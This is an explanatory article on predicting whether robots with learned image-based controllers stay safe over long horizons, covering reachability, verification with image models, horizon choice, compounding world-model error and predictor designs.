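# Predicting whether a robot with a neural controller will stay safe over long horizons

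## Learned robot controllers and what it means to predict their safety

A learned robot controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings, often camera images, into actions such as steering angles or joint motions. Engineers train the network on examples or by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand. Such a controller can steer a car around a track or fly a drone without explicitly estimating the machine's position or speed, but training does not guarantee that the robot will stay safe in every situation. Safety prediction uses a second program to estimate, from the same images and the controller's actions, whether the robot will still be safe seconds or minutes later. A good estimate leaves time to brake or call a person.

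A neural network can steer a small race car using images from one forward-facing camera. The car is safe as long as it stays on the track. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) studied how to predict whether such a car will stay safe. They used a simulated racing car and small physical cars called Donkey Cars, which had to keep to the right-hand lane of a two-lane track.

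### The closed loop

At time step i the car has a state xᵢ, the physical quantities that determine what happens next, such as position, heading and speed. The camera turns the state into an image, yᵢ = o(xᵢ). The controller, or policy, computes an action from the image, uᵢ = h(yᵢ), and the car's physics determine the next state from the current state and action, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ). The camera then produces an image of the new state, and the cycle repeats. Safety is given by a function φ(x), which is 1 when the car is on the track and 0 when it is off. Mao and colleagues assume that the predictor can use h, since anyone can feed the network an image and read off the action, but that f and o are unknown. Nobody has written down how the tyres grip the floor, or how the car's position and the lighting determine several thousand pixel values.

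A single image rarely determines a robot's state. A picture of a car entering a bend can look the same at walking pace and at full speed, even though only the slower car may get through. For this reason, *V-MORALS* (2026), a method for analysing a controller from images alone, uses short sequences of frames. A sequence shows speed and direction, and the controller's recent actions provide further information. For example, if the steering angle has not changed by the middle of a turn, the car is less likely to get through it. Even then, worn tyres or dust beyond the bend can decide the outcome without being visible in the recent frames. Partial observability is the condition in which the observations so far do not determine the state.

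Future safety is therefore a probability given the observations, even if the physics contain no randomness. The last m images leave a spread of possible states, which Mao and colleagues model as a belief distribution, and each possible state has its own future. The quantity to estimate is

P( φ(xᵢ₊ₖ) = 1 | yᵢ₋ₘ₊₁, …, yᵢ ),

the safety chance at horizon k, where k counts the time steps ahead. Suppose the recent frames fit a car with fresh tyres and a car with worn ones, the first three times as likely as the second, and only fresh tyres hold the coming bend. The safety chance is 75%, although each of the two cars has a settled future. Random disturbances to the motion or the camera enter the same number. A predictor has good calibration if, of the cases to which it gives 75%, about 75% turn out safe. A predictor that gives a plain yes or no can err in two ways, by a missed hazard (an unsafe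 case that it calls safe) or by a false alarm (a safe case that it calls unsafe).

### Controllers and the programs around them

Most image controllers come from reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Mao and colleagues trained the controller of their simulated racing car this way. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy recorded examples. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained lane-following controllers to copy a hand-tuned conventional steering program, and a drone controller by reinforcement learning. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a much larger pretrained network that turns images and a written instruction into robot actions,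 typically arm movements. Each of these networks takes the place of h in the loop.

Since f and o are unknown, many predictors rely on a learned substitute. A world model is a network that encodes observations and predicts how they will change, usually given the robot's actions. Its encoder compresses an image, or a history of images, into a latent state, which is a short list of numbers (32 in the experiments of Mao and colleagues). A rollout is one run of the robot from start to end, or one imagined run inside a world model. One family of learned safety predictors evaluates imagined rollouts.

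Other programs handle what happens after the prediction. A monitor scores the running robot's risk of failure and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A safety filter also intervenes, replacing the controller's action unless it classifies the action as safe. The behaviour that takes over, such as braking to a halt, is called the fallback or backup policy.

### Methods that start from the state

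Control engineers have established tools for a closely related problem, provided they know the state and the equations of motion. One is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which starts with a failure set, here all the states in which the car is off the track. It then computes the unsafe set, which *Contract2Reach* (2026) defines as every state from which the car enters the failure set within a time T whatever actions it takes. A car one metre from the edge, at full speed and pointing outwards, is in the unsafe set even though it is still on the track. This form of the analysis assumes the best possible driving, so it does not give the safety chance under a particular network, which can still crash the car from a state outside the unsafe set.

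The usual solvers store one value for every point of a grid over the state variables. With 101 grid points per variable, according to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 100 million, and six need more than a trillion, which take several terabytes to store. A seven-joint arm has at least 14 variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint, and would need about 10²⁸ points. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) finds that computation grows exponentially with the number of continuous state variables but only linearly with the horizon. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) estimates that grids are practical up to roughly five or six variables. Neural networks can replace the grid, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi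 Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on benchmark problems of up to 80 dimensions.

Control barrier functions require less computation while the robot is running. The engineer finds a function b(x) of the robot's state x that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge, and for which some available action always satisfies db/dt ≥ −c·b(x), where c is a positive constant. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks towards zero as the state approaches the edge, so the state never crosses it. A safety filter then only has to check one inequality per step. However, the inequality depends on x, and *V-MORALS* lists the need for a low-dimensional state as a limitation of these methods.

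A third approach, closed-loop verification, analyses the actual network. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe a version that divides the state space into small cells. For each cell c, a verifier bounds the lowest and highest action that the network can output for any state in the cell. It puts the cell and that range of actions through f, which gives a region containing every possible next state, and it counts each cell that the region touches as reachable. Failure cells receive the value F(c) = 1. Every other cell takes the largest value found among its reachable next cells:

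F(c) = max F(c′) over all reachable c′.

A cell with F(c) = 0 is proven safe, but one with F(c) = 1 could be safe or unsafe, because the regions are larger than the true sets of next states and the excess builds up with each step.

This procedure does not work when the network takes images as input, because the cells must then divide up pixel space. Even an image of 8 × 16 pixels has 128 inputs, and two bins per pixel make 2¹²⁸ cells. The set of images to cover is also hard to specify. For a taxiing aircraft, as Katz and colleagues point out, one would have to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway. A solver that could handle many more dimensions would still not be enough, since it needs an equation for how each dimension changes, and no one has such equations for pixels. The safety property concerns positions, but the controller responds to images, so a proof needs a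 model of the camera to connect the two.

### Replacing the camera with an image model

Katz and colleagues trained such a model for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. The aircraft's state has two variables, its distance from the centreline and its heading error. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They trained it on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The generator takes the two state variables and two noise inputs, which represent variation such as whether a centreline dash is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so the cell method applies again. Using 16,384 cells, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts within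 the runway's limits with a reasonably small heading error, and that it settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image lay from the nearest generated one, but this gives evidence only about the stretch of runway in those images, not about rain or dusk. They also narrowed the range of the noise inputs from ±1 to ±0.8 after finding artefacts near the ends.

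In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that those noise inputs harm verification because they have no physical meaning, so the verifier must allow them a wide range and covers images that the camera would never deliver. Their image model has no noise inputs and renders one image per state. Training also penalises any difference between the controller's action on the rendered image and its action on the real one. Across four benchmarks, the resulting bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. The proofs covered 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds for a cart balancing a pole and 2 seconds for a braking car.

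A model that produces only one image per state cannot represent changes in lighting. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) add inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range, so it is clear which conditions a proof covers. They also built a stronger verifier and ran it on an emergency-braking benchmark with 32 × 32-pixel images, two state variables and a horizon of 11.9 seconds. For a grayscale GAN camera from earlier work, it decided all 10,000 cells, 6,536 of them safe and 3,464 unsafe, in 1,043 GPU-hours. The previous method had left 38% undecided. A cell can be unsafe under any controller, because with the benchmark's constants a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 metres to stop under full braking, and many starts are closer than that. With their own colour image model, they have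 decided over 80% of the cells, using a convolutional perception network because the benchmark's original one takes more computation to verify. The guarantee holds for the image model, and no formal result connects that model to a real camera.

Ma and colleagues come closest to the race car. They drove a one-tenth-scale car through a miniature city and adapted an image generator to it with 400 hand-labelled photographs. Their guarantee is worst-case over everything the generator can render but statistical over starting states. If V of N randomly drawn starts pass verification, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new start is safe is at least

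V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ).

With their N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the deduction is only about three percentage points. The larger assumptions are that f is known and that every real image lies within a small distance of one that the generator can make. They tested the second assumption on held-out images and found that the average error fell quickly as the generator received more noise inputs. However, the theorem requires a bound on the error for the worst image, which an average does not provide. The images were grayscale, and those for the driving tasks were 8 × 16 pixels.

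### Replacing the controller with simpler ones

The other approach approximates the controller rather than the camera. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) train several small networks, each for one part of the state space, to reproduce the image controller's actions from the true state. Existing tools can verify these networks and compute their reachable sets, which contain all the states the system can reach by a given step. Because the networks do not match the original controller exactly, they widen the sets by an amount calculated with conformal prediction. This method uses held-out cases to set an error bound so that a chosen error rate holds on average for new cases of the same kind.

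In each region, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues drew 60 random starts, ran the image controller and its small stand-in from each, and recorded the largest distance between the two trajectories. For an error rate α = 0.05, the bound is the 58th smallest of the 60 distances, because ⌈61 × 0.95⌉ = 58. They enlarge the reachable set by this bound on every side. The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the 60 starts and the new one would not change their joint distribution. It gives at least 95% confidence for starts drawn in the same way, which is weaker than a proof for every start.

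They tested the method on three simulated tasks, comparing its verdicts with simulations from each cell. It certified 79% of the truly safe cells for an inverted pendulum, 72% for a car climbing a hill and 75% for a cart balancing a pole. A purely statistical baseline without reachable sets certified 66%, 47% and 67%. At least 97.9% of the cells the method certified were safe. A variant that bounds the difference in actions, not trajectories, certified fewer cells on every task, and only 27% on the hill. When the researchers added noise to the state before rendering the image, the share of safe pendulum cells certified fell from 79% to 53% at the higher noise level, but nearly all the certified cells were still safe. The method needs no model of the camera, but it does need f and a laboratory phase in which extra sensors or human labels supply the true state for each image. Ruchkin and Geng,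 in a poster also titled *Bridging Dimensions*, list removing the need for unlimited labelled pairs of trajectories as an open problem.

### Predicting without the state

Both routes produce a map of starting states. The race car has no sensor that reports its state, so even a complete map would not show whether the car is inside the safe region at a given moment. *V-MORALS* instead builds the map in a learned latent space from image rollouts labeled as successes or failures, and needs neither f nor the true state. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the size of the latent state, and images typically require a larger one. The map also describes the learned dynamics rather than the robot's own. Learned safety predictors estimate the chance of staying safe directly from recent images and actions, without a map or a proof.

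That estimate is hard to get right because the horizon is long, each image has thousands of pixels, the state is only partially observable, and the conditions of use may differ from those of training or calibration (distribution shift).

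## Choosing the unsafe event and how far ahead to predict it

Before training a safety predictor, the engineer has to decide which event counts as unsafe, whether it matters at one moment or over a whole period, and how many time steps ahead to predict. The horizon must be long enough for the robot to respond to a warning, but short enough that the predictions are still accurate enough to use.

### One moment or the whole window

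A car that leaves the track after step i and returns by step i + k counts as safe if the target is safety at step i + k alone, but as unsafe if the target is safety at every step from i + 1 to i + k. Mao and colleagues say they aim to predict whether the car stays on the track for the next k frames, but their formal definition and training labels cover only step i + k.

The probability that a robot is safe at a given step can be much higher than the probability that it stays safe at every step until then. Suppose a car on the track has a 0.1% chance of leaving it at each step, and a car off the track has a 5% chance of returning at each step. In the long run, the car spends 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05), or about 2%, of its time off the track. A car that starts on the track therefore has about a 98% chance of being on it 1,000 steps from now, but only a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of staying on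 it for all 1,000 steps.

The chance of being safe at each step does not generally determine the chance of staying safe for the whole window. If each of the next 20 steps has a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all 20 are safe could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on whether the unsafe steps fall in different runs or in the same ones. For an event that ends the run, such as a fall, the chance of being safe at step k equals the chance of staying safe through step k, because a robot that is still upright at step k has been upright all along.

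### Failure under this controller or under any controller

The chance of staying safe depends on which network is driving. One could instead predict failure that no controller could prevent, which is the target of reachability analysis. *Inevitable collision states* studies this target for collisions with fixed and moving obstacles. A textbook section, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. Even braking at 10 m/s², the vehicle would need about 39 metres to stop. At low speeds the region of inevitable collision is hardly larger than the obstacle, but it grows rapidly with speed.

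*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how to learn this kind of target in a world model. A classifier supplies a margin l(z), which is negative when the latent state z shows a failure. The value of a state is then

V(z) = min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that follows action a. A negative value means that the robot will fail even under the best possible policy. Putting the network's own action in place of the maximum gives a value for that particular controller, Vₕ(z) = min{ l(z), Vₕ(z′) }, which can never be higher than V(z).

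An alarm can prevent a failure when Vₕ is negative but V is positive, meaning the network would crash the car but some other action would avoid the crash. A predictor that detects only negative V warns too late for any action to help. Vₕ is also easier to label, since the engineer can run the robot and record whether it fails. But retraining the controller changes the correct labels for Vₕ, whereas V depends only on the robot and its surroundings.

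### Safety violations and task failures

Even "no collisions" is ambiguous when other things move. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) starts from the idea that a robot is safe if it never causes a collision for which it is to blame. Passive safety requires the robot to be at rest before any collision happens. Passive friendly safety also requires it to leave others enough room to manoeuvre. If a robot stops in front of a cyclist who has no room to avoid it and rides into it, the run is safe under passive safety but unsafe under passive friendly safety.

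Predictors for robot arms often target task failure rather than unsafe events. An arm can fail harmlessly by hovering above a cup until time runs out, or deliver the cup but knock over a glass on the way. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) separates erratic failures, in which the policy's planned actions change inconsistently over time, from progress failures, in which the arm acts consistently but does not solve the task. Its monitor, Sentinel, uses a statistical measure to detect erratic failures and a vision-language model to detect progress failures. It detects both as they occur rather than predicting them.

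When a robot fails by not making progress, the failure has no obvious starting frame and becomes definite only at a deadline. *ReAP* (2026), a monitoring method for manipulation policies, labels frames using only the final outcome, so it doesn't need to mark the start. Every frame of a successful run gets the label 0. Frame t of a failed run with T frames gets t/(T − 1), so the label rises steadily to 1. If an arm drops a cup at frame 80 of a 101-frame run, frame 50 already has the label 0.5, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

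These labels are easy to produce, but they do not represent the probability of failure within a fixed horizon. A network that matches them on average outputs the probability that the run fails, multiplied by the expected fraction of the run that has passed. Halfway through a run with a 60% chance of failure, it outputs 0.3. An alarm can trigger when the score crosses a threshold, but a score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% risk of failure.

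### A label, a probability or a time

Mao and colleagues distinguish predictors that output a safe-or-unsafe label, the chance of staying safe, or an interval around that chance. They conclude that predicting the chance is better than predicting the label when a robot's future is highly uncertain. In the earlier example of the worn tyres, the chance of staying safe is 75%, so the best label is "safe", which is wrong in a quarter of such cases and is the same label that a 99% chance would get.

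Predicting the time to the first violation would cover every horizon with one number, but Mao and colleagues report that their predictors of this kind did poorly. They suggest that the range of possible outputs was too complex and the training too weakly constrained. Also, a run that ends without a violation gives only a lower bound on the time, and a car that will either leave the track at the next bend or finish the lap has no meaningful average time to violation.

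Comparing predictions for windows of different lengths can show when the first violation is likely to occur. If the chance of staying safe is 98% for 20 steps and 90% for 40 steps, there is an 8% chance that the first violation falls between steps 21 and 40.

### The shortest useful horizon

A warning must come early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the race car drives at v = 3 m/s and brakes at b = 3 m/s², and that τ = 0.2 s pass between the camera frame and the first braking force. This delay includes the time to process the image, run the predictor and move the brake. The car comes to rest after

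τ + v/b = 0.2 + 3/3 = 1.2 s,

or 24 frames at 20 frames per second. Meanwhile it travels vτ + v²/2b = 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 m.

A horizon of 24 frames (1.2 s) covers the entire response, which is longer than necessary for a fixed edge straight ahead. At a constant 3 m/s, the car would reach an edge 2.1 metres away in 0.7 s, so a warning 14 frames before the crossing would be just enough. The car needs the full 1.2 s if it must be at rest by the time a hazard arrives and that time does not depend on the car's motion, such as when another vehicle enters its lane.

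Moving obstacles also increase the distance that the car needs. *Reactive Integrated Mission and Motion planning* (2017) uses the condition that a moving robot's distance to an obstacle must exceed

v²/2b + Vv/b + D,

where V is the obstacle's speed and D is a safety margin. For a person walking towards the car at 1 m/s, the middle term adds one metre. During the 0.2 s delay the two approach each other by another 0.8 metres, which brings the total to 3.3 metres plus the margin.

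Speed has a large effect on these numbers. At 6 m/s the same car needs 2.2 s, or 44 frames, and 7.2 metres to stop. The numbers also depend on the fallback. *How Fast Is Too Fast?* analyses how perception delay limits the speed of a robot that steers around obstacles without slowing down. A sideways move of 0.3 metres at 3 m/s² takes about 0.45 s, so with the same delay the car would need only 13 frames. A remote operator who takes five seconds to react would add 100 frames. A monitor that waits for three consecutive alarming frames adds two frames.

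Predicting far enough ahead does not help if the predictor no longer has information about the danger. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. The robot's internal state no longer contains the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path. By the time the error becomes apparent, the delay in execution may leave too little time to stop.

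### How prediction errors grow

A world model usually reaches step k by feeding its own output back in as input, over and over. Let dₖ be the distance between the predicted state and the true state at step k. Let e be the largest error that the model makes in one step from a correct state. The sensitivity L states how far apart two nearby states can move in one step: if their distance is d now, it is at most L·d one step later. At every step the old error grows by at most a factor of L, and a new error of at most e comes on top:

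dₖ ≤ L·dₖ₋₁ + e.

Starting from d₀ = 0 and substituting repeatedly gives

dₖ ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = e(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1).

If L is exactly 1, the sum is k·e. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves this bound for random dynamics too, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The paper also shows that L can be the smaller of the model's sensitivity and the real system's, and that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models.

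With a one-step error of 1 cm, the bound takes these values:

| Sensitivity L | 24 steps | 60 steps | 180 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 cm | 19 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.00 | 24 cm | 60 cm | 1.8 m |
| 1.02 | 30 cm | 1.1 m | 17 m |

The three cases are still similar at 24 steps. At 180 steps, a model with L = 1.02 may predict that the car is on a different part of the track, while the error with L = 0.95 never exceeds e/(1 − L) = 20 cm.

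When L is above 1, reducing the model's one-step error extends the horizon only slowly. Suppose the model predicts that the car will be 50 cm inside the edge of the track. With L = 1.02 and a one-step error of 1 cm, the bound guarantees that the car is on the track for up to 35 steps. Halving the one-step error extends this to 55 steps, and a tenfold reduction extends it to 121. Even a bounded error can matter, since an error of 20 cm is enough to change whether a car driving 10 cm from the edge is predicted to stay on the track.

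The theorem assumes a fixed sequence of actions, but a controller reacts to what the camera shows. When the controller is running, each step is the whole cycle from one state to the next, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, h(o(xᵢ))). A stabilising controller makes L smaller for this cycle. Suppose two cars start 10 cm apart across the lane, and the controller steers both towards the centre. If L = 0.95, they are less than 4 cm apart after 20 steps. The controller removes small prediction errors just as it removes small driving errors. If both cars followed the same fixed steering sequence instead, a small difference in heading would move them further and further apart.

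To benefit from this, the world model has to compute the controller's action from each imagined observation. This adds another source of error, because the network may steer differently when an imagined image is blurred or distorted. The benefit also disappears where the controller stops working. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a small change of state at the boundary between stability and instability can have a large effect, as when a push to a robot's leg makes it fall. A safety predictor has to be accurate near this boundary.

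Fan and Ramadge also discuss how planning with learned models accumulates error over long horizons but leads to shortsighted decisions over short ones. In earlier theory for random dynamics, the error in the total predicted reward grows with the square of the rollout length, because the predicted distribution drifts further from the true one at each step and the total adds up the errors from all the steps. Fan and Ramadge prove that short model rollouts reduce the error when they start from states the robot actually visited. A predictor that runs again on every new camera frame gets a similar benefit, since none of its rollouts is longer than k steps.

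### Measurements of compounding error

The bound describes the worst case, while experiments show how errors develop in practice. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks on simulated linear systems with three state variables. They varied the eigenvalues, which determine whether a disturbance dies out (magnitude below 1) or grows (above 1). In stable systems, the prediction error soon settled at a constant level. It rose quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and beyond 1 it grew so fast that they could not plot it. Across their tests, which also included a cart-pole, a quadrotor and a robot arm, the system's dynamics affected the error more than the type of model did.

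As with hidden tyre wear, the network could not know how strongly a given action would move the system, because they redrew the effect of the actions at random for every run. Setting all actions to zero reduced the error about a hundredfold, so much of the original error came from missing information, and training the same network further would not have removed that part.

Predicting in a latent space can slow the growth of errors. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of quadrotor models running on their own predictions with the errors of the same models given the true past states. After 60 steps, or three seconds, the error was about 2.4 times as large on its own predictions for a network that predicted the physical state directly, and about 1.4 times as large for the paper's latent model.

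The full method reduced the mean position error from 8.80 to 1.43 metres, but the latent space accounts for only part of this. The error was still 5.56 metres when an ordinary network translated latent states back into positions. The rest of the gain came from a translator with the basic equations of motion built in. A different latent model with this translator reached 1.53 metres. All these models received estimates of position, speed and orientation, which a predictor working from camera images does not have.

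The common remedy of training a model on many steps at once does not always work. In cart-pole experiments, *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) found that the error of one model trained this way grew steadily during the rollout. An extra constraint on the latent space kept the error bounded, and a similar model trained on single steps stayed close to the true trajectory throughout.

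*Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) measured the quality of model-generated images at horizons from 8 to 64 frames. At 64 frames, its memory method, ReCAP, lowered a standard measure of visual difference from 0.159 to 0.106 on one robot dataset and from 0.233 to 0.204 on another, compared with a model that used the full context. An image can score well on such a measure and still show the car on the wrong side of the lane boundary. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that partial observability, branching futures and abrupt changes such as contact make long rollouts brittle even when each step is accurate. It recommends models whose errors stay bounded and calibrated over the horizon the task requires.

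### Why long-range forecasts approach the average

Even with a perfect world model, the prediction horizon would be limited, because the observations contain only so much information about the future. If the camera shows the next six metres of track, a car at 3 m/s reaches the end of the visible track in two seconds, or 40 frames. Beyond that, the predictor can rely only on what tracks are usually like and how often this controller fails on them.

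For the car that can leave the track and return, knowing whether it is on the track now helps less the further ahead we predict. Suppose this is the predictor's only input. The correct chance that the car will be safe 20 steps from now is 99% if it is on the track and 64% if it is off. At 60 steps the figures are 98% and 94%. At 100 steps both are about 98%, which is the average over all moments.

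A calibrated predictor has to follow this pattern because it cannot stay confident without supporting information. Good calibration therefore does not guarantee a useful forecast. A predictor that always outputs the average safety rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one. In the racing-car tests of Mao and colleagues, one image network's F1 score, a measure of how well it separates safe from unsafe cases, fell from 88% at 60 steps to 74% at 180, while its calibration error stayed below one percentage point.

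The average failure rate depends on the target and the horizon. Mao and colleagues found that the balance of safe and unsafe labels shifted as the horizon k grew, so they resampled their training data to contain equal numbers of both. Resampling helps a network learn the rarer class, but it also trains the network on data with a 50% failure rate, so its raw scores need correction before anyone can use them as probabilities.

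### How small risks add up

For a window target, the average moves steadily towards failure as the window gets longer. If a robot that has been safe so far has a probability p of failing at each step, the chance that it fails within k steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a risk per step of p = 0.1%, the total risk is 2.4% over 24 steps, 16% over 180 steps and 63% over 1,000 steps. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, the risk per step must be about 0.001%. At 20 frames per second, 1,000 steps take only 50 seconds, so a predictor for a manipulation task that lasts minutes must cover many more steps.

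The formula holds only if the risk per step stays the same among the surviving runs, and often it doesn't. Suppose half the cars have worn tyres and a 0.2% risk per step, while the other half have no risk. The average risk at the start is again 0.1%, but the chance of failure within 1,000 steps is 43%, because the cars with no risk make up a growing share of the survivors. That chance is 86% for a car with worn tyres and zero for the others. A predictor that can identify worn tyres from the way a car moves is therefore useful over all 1,000 steps, even though predictions of the car's exact position become useless much earlier.

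### A test of different horizons on a legged robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) tested several horizons on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Its safety critic is a group of networks that estimate whether the robot will complete the next H steps without an event that ends the run, such as a fall. The critic uses the robot's state and action, not camera images. A safety filter adjusts the walking controller's action when the critic's estimate drops too far, and the controller trains together with this filter.

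The study compared prediction windows (H) of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, at 50 steps per second. A state is labeled unsafe if a failure occurs anywhere within the window, so a state 40 steps before a fall is safe for H = 25 and unsafe for H = 50. During training, an unsafe state n steps before the failure has a weight of 0.95ⁿ, because distant failures are less certain to follow from the current state. The weight is about 0.28 at 25 steps before a fall and 0.08 at 50.

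All training took place on flat ground. The tests used random pushes twice as strong as in training, strong action noise, and both flat and uneven ground, with five training runs for each setting. The 25-step window (H = 25, or half a second) gave the best or nearly the best success rates over a wide range of disturbances, especially under pushes and on uneven ground. With H = 1, the filter reacted too late, and the robot failed more often as the disturbances increased. With H = 50, the filter intervened too much, which lowered walking performance and, in some conditions, the success rate.

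Ju and colleagues attribute the problems at 50 steps to noisier labels and to overfitting, which makes the critic too pessimistic in unfamiliar conditions. Random pushes are a plausible cause. If a push 40 steps from now knocks the robot over, the robot's present state contains no sign of it, yet the 50-step label is "unsafe". From such labels, the critic can learn little more than how often the robot falls in training, and this rate changes when the pushes become stronger.

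The experiment measured how well the whole robot performed rather than how accurate the predictions were. Since the controller was trained together with the filter, each horizon also produced a different controller. The appendix lists a horizon of 5 steps, which matches none of the four in the comparison. The result is good evidence that a longer horizon can make a safety system worse, but weaker evidence about which horizon is best.

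In a separate test with pushes, the critic's warning came an average of 30 steps (0.6 seconds) before a failure on flat ground and 25 steps (0.5 seconds) before one on uneven ground. That may be enough for a legged robot that can correct its next step. The race car, with its 0.2-second delay and 3 m/s² brakes, could stop within half a second only from 0.9 m/s or slower.

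## Building a predictor from camera images and past actions

Once the engineer has chosen the event and the horizon, recorded runs of the robot can supply training examples. The predictor can predict safety directly from recent images, or it can forecast what will happen and then classify the forecast as safe or unsafe. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) compared the two designs in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* and found the direct one more accurate. In 2025, Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer networks and reported that the forecasting design was more accurate.

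### Turning recorded runs into examples

Each example consists of a window of the last m images, the controller's action at each image, and a label for whether the robot was safe k steps later. For the simulated racing car, the 2023 study used m = 15 and horizons from 10 to 200 steps. With k = 60, the first window of a run contains frames 1 to 15, and its label comes from frame 75. A run of T frames gives T − m − k + 1 examples, so 1,000 frames give 926 examples at k = 60 and 786 at k = 200.

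Neighbouring windows share 14 of their 15 images. If they were split between the training and test data, a predictor could score well on the test by memorising. Mao and colleagues state that each of their examples comes from an independent trajectory. For the racing car, they collected 240,000 examples for training and 60,000 each for calibration, validation and testing. For a simulated cart that balances a pole, they collected 90,000 for each of the four sets.

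A simulator provides the car's position, so its images can be labeled automatically. For the physical Donkey Cars, people labeled over 10,000 images by hand, which took 5 to 10 hours including corrections. At 20 frames per second, 10,000 images cover less than nine minutes of driving. Adding more prediction horizons requires no extra labeling, because for a horizon of k frames, the label of a window ending at frame i is the label of frame i + k.

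A camera mounted above the track could replace most of this work. A program would locate the car in each overhead image and check which side of the lane boundary it is on. The two cameras' clocks would have to agree closely, since a car at 3 m/s moves 15 cm between frames. The method also works only where someone can install the overhead camera.

Examples of failures are harder to collect than labels. Mao and colleagues used simulators instead of recorded driving data such as the Waymo Open Dataset because real recordings rarely contain safety violations. If a physical car leaves its lane once every ten minutes and takes one second to return, an hour of driving recorded at 20 frames per second contains 72,000 frames, of which only 120 are unsafe. Those frames come from six incidents, so a network could fit them by memorising six places on the track.

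Both studies balance the classes by resampling, which adds no new incidents. In this hypothetical hour, each unsafe frame would appear about 600 times as often as each safe one, but the network would still have only six incidents to learn from. Engineers can provoke more failures by adding random actions or steering the car towards the edge. The network can learn from these runs what leaving the track looks like, but engineers can't use them to estimate how often this controller leaves it.

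### Classifying directly

A monolithic predictor is a classifier that maps the window to a verdict without forecasting anything. The simplest one in the two studies is a small convolutional neural network (CNN) that receives only the latest image. Another is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which receives encoded images and actions, processes them one step at a time, and carries a memory forward.

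These classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss. If the true safety chance in some situation is p and the network outputs q, the expected loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. With enough data in natural proportions, a monolithic predictor would therefore output the safety chance itself. In practice, balanced training data and overfitting distort the output, and both studies correct it afterwards on separate data. A monolithic predictor also needs complete retraining for every new horizon.

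### Forecasting first

A composite predictor divides the work between an encoder, a forecaster and an evaluator. The encoder in most of the experiments is part of a variational autoencoder (VAE). It compresses an image of 4,096 pixels into a latent state, from which a decoder reconstructs the image. Training minimises

L = L_recon + λ·L_latent,

where L_recon is the squared pixel error of the reconstruction, and L_latent keeps the latent states close to a standard bell curve. The second term encourages nearby latent states to decode to similar images, so that a slightly wrong forecast still corresponds to a plausible scene.

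Neither term refers to safety. In 2023, Mao and colleagues tried adding a third, which penalised the encoder when a safety classifier misclassified the reconstructed image. It made almost no difference. Accuracy was 96.7% with the extra term and 96.8% without it on the racing car, and 97.2% with it and 97.6% without it on the cart pole. The same type of classifier reached 99.7% and 98.8% on the original images, so compression lowers accuracy by one to three percentage points even before any forecasting.

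The 2025 study also used a vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE). Its encoder replaces each output vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, much like rounding a number. This loses some detail but can remove small errors.

The forecaster takes the latent states in the window and predicts the latent states up to k steps ahead. The studies tested LSTMs, a bidirectional LSTM that also processes the window backwards, and a Transformer, in which every time step can use information from every other step in the window. Training compares each forecast with the encoding of the image the camera later recorded. This requires no safety labels, so an engineer can train the encoder and the forecaster on many hours of unlabeled driving and save the labeled images for the evaluator.

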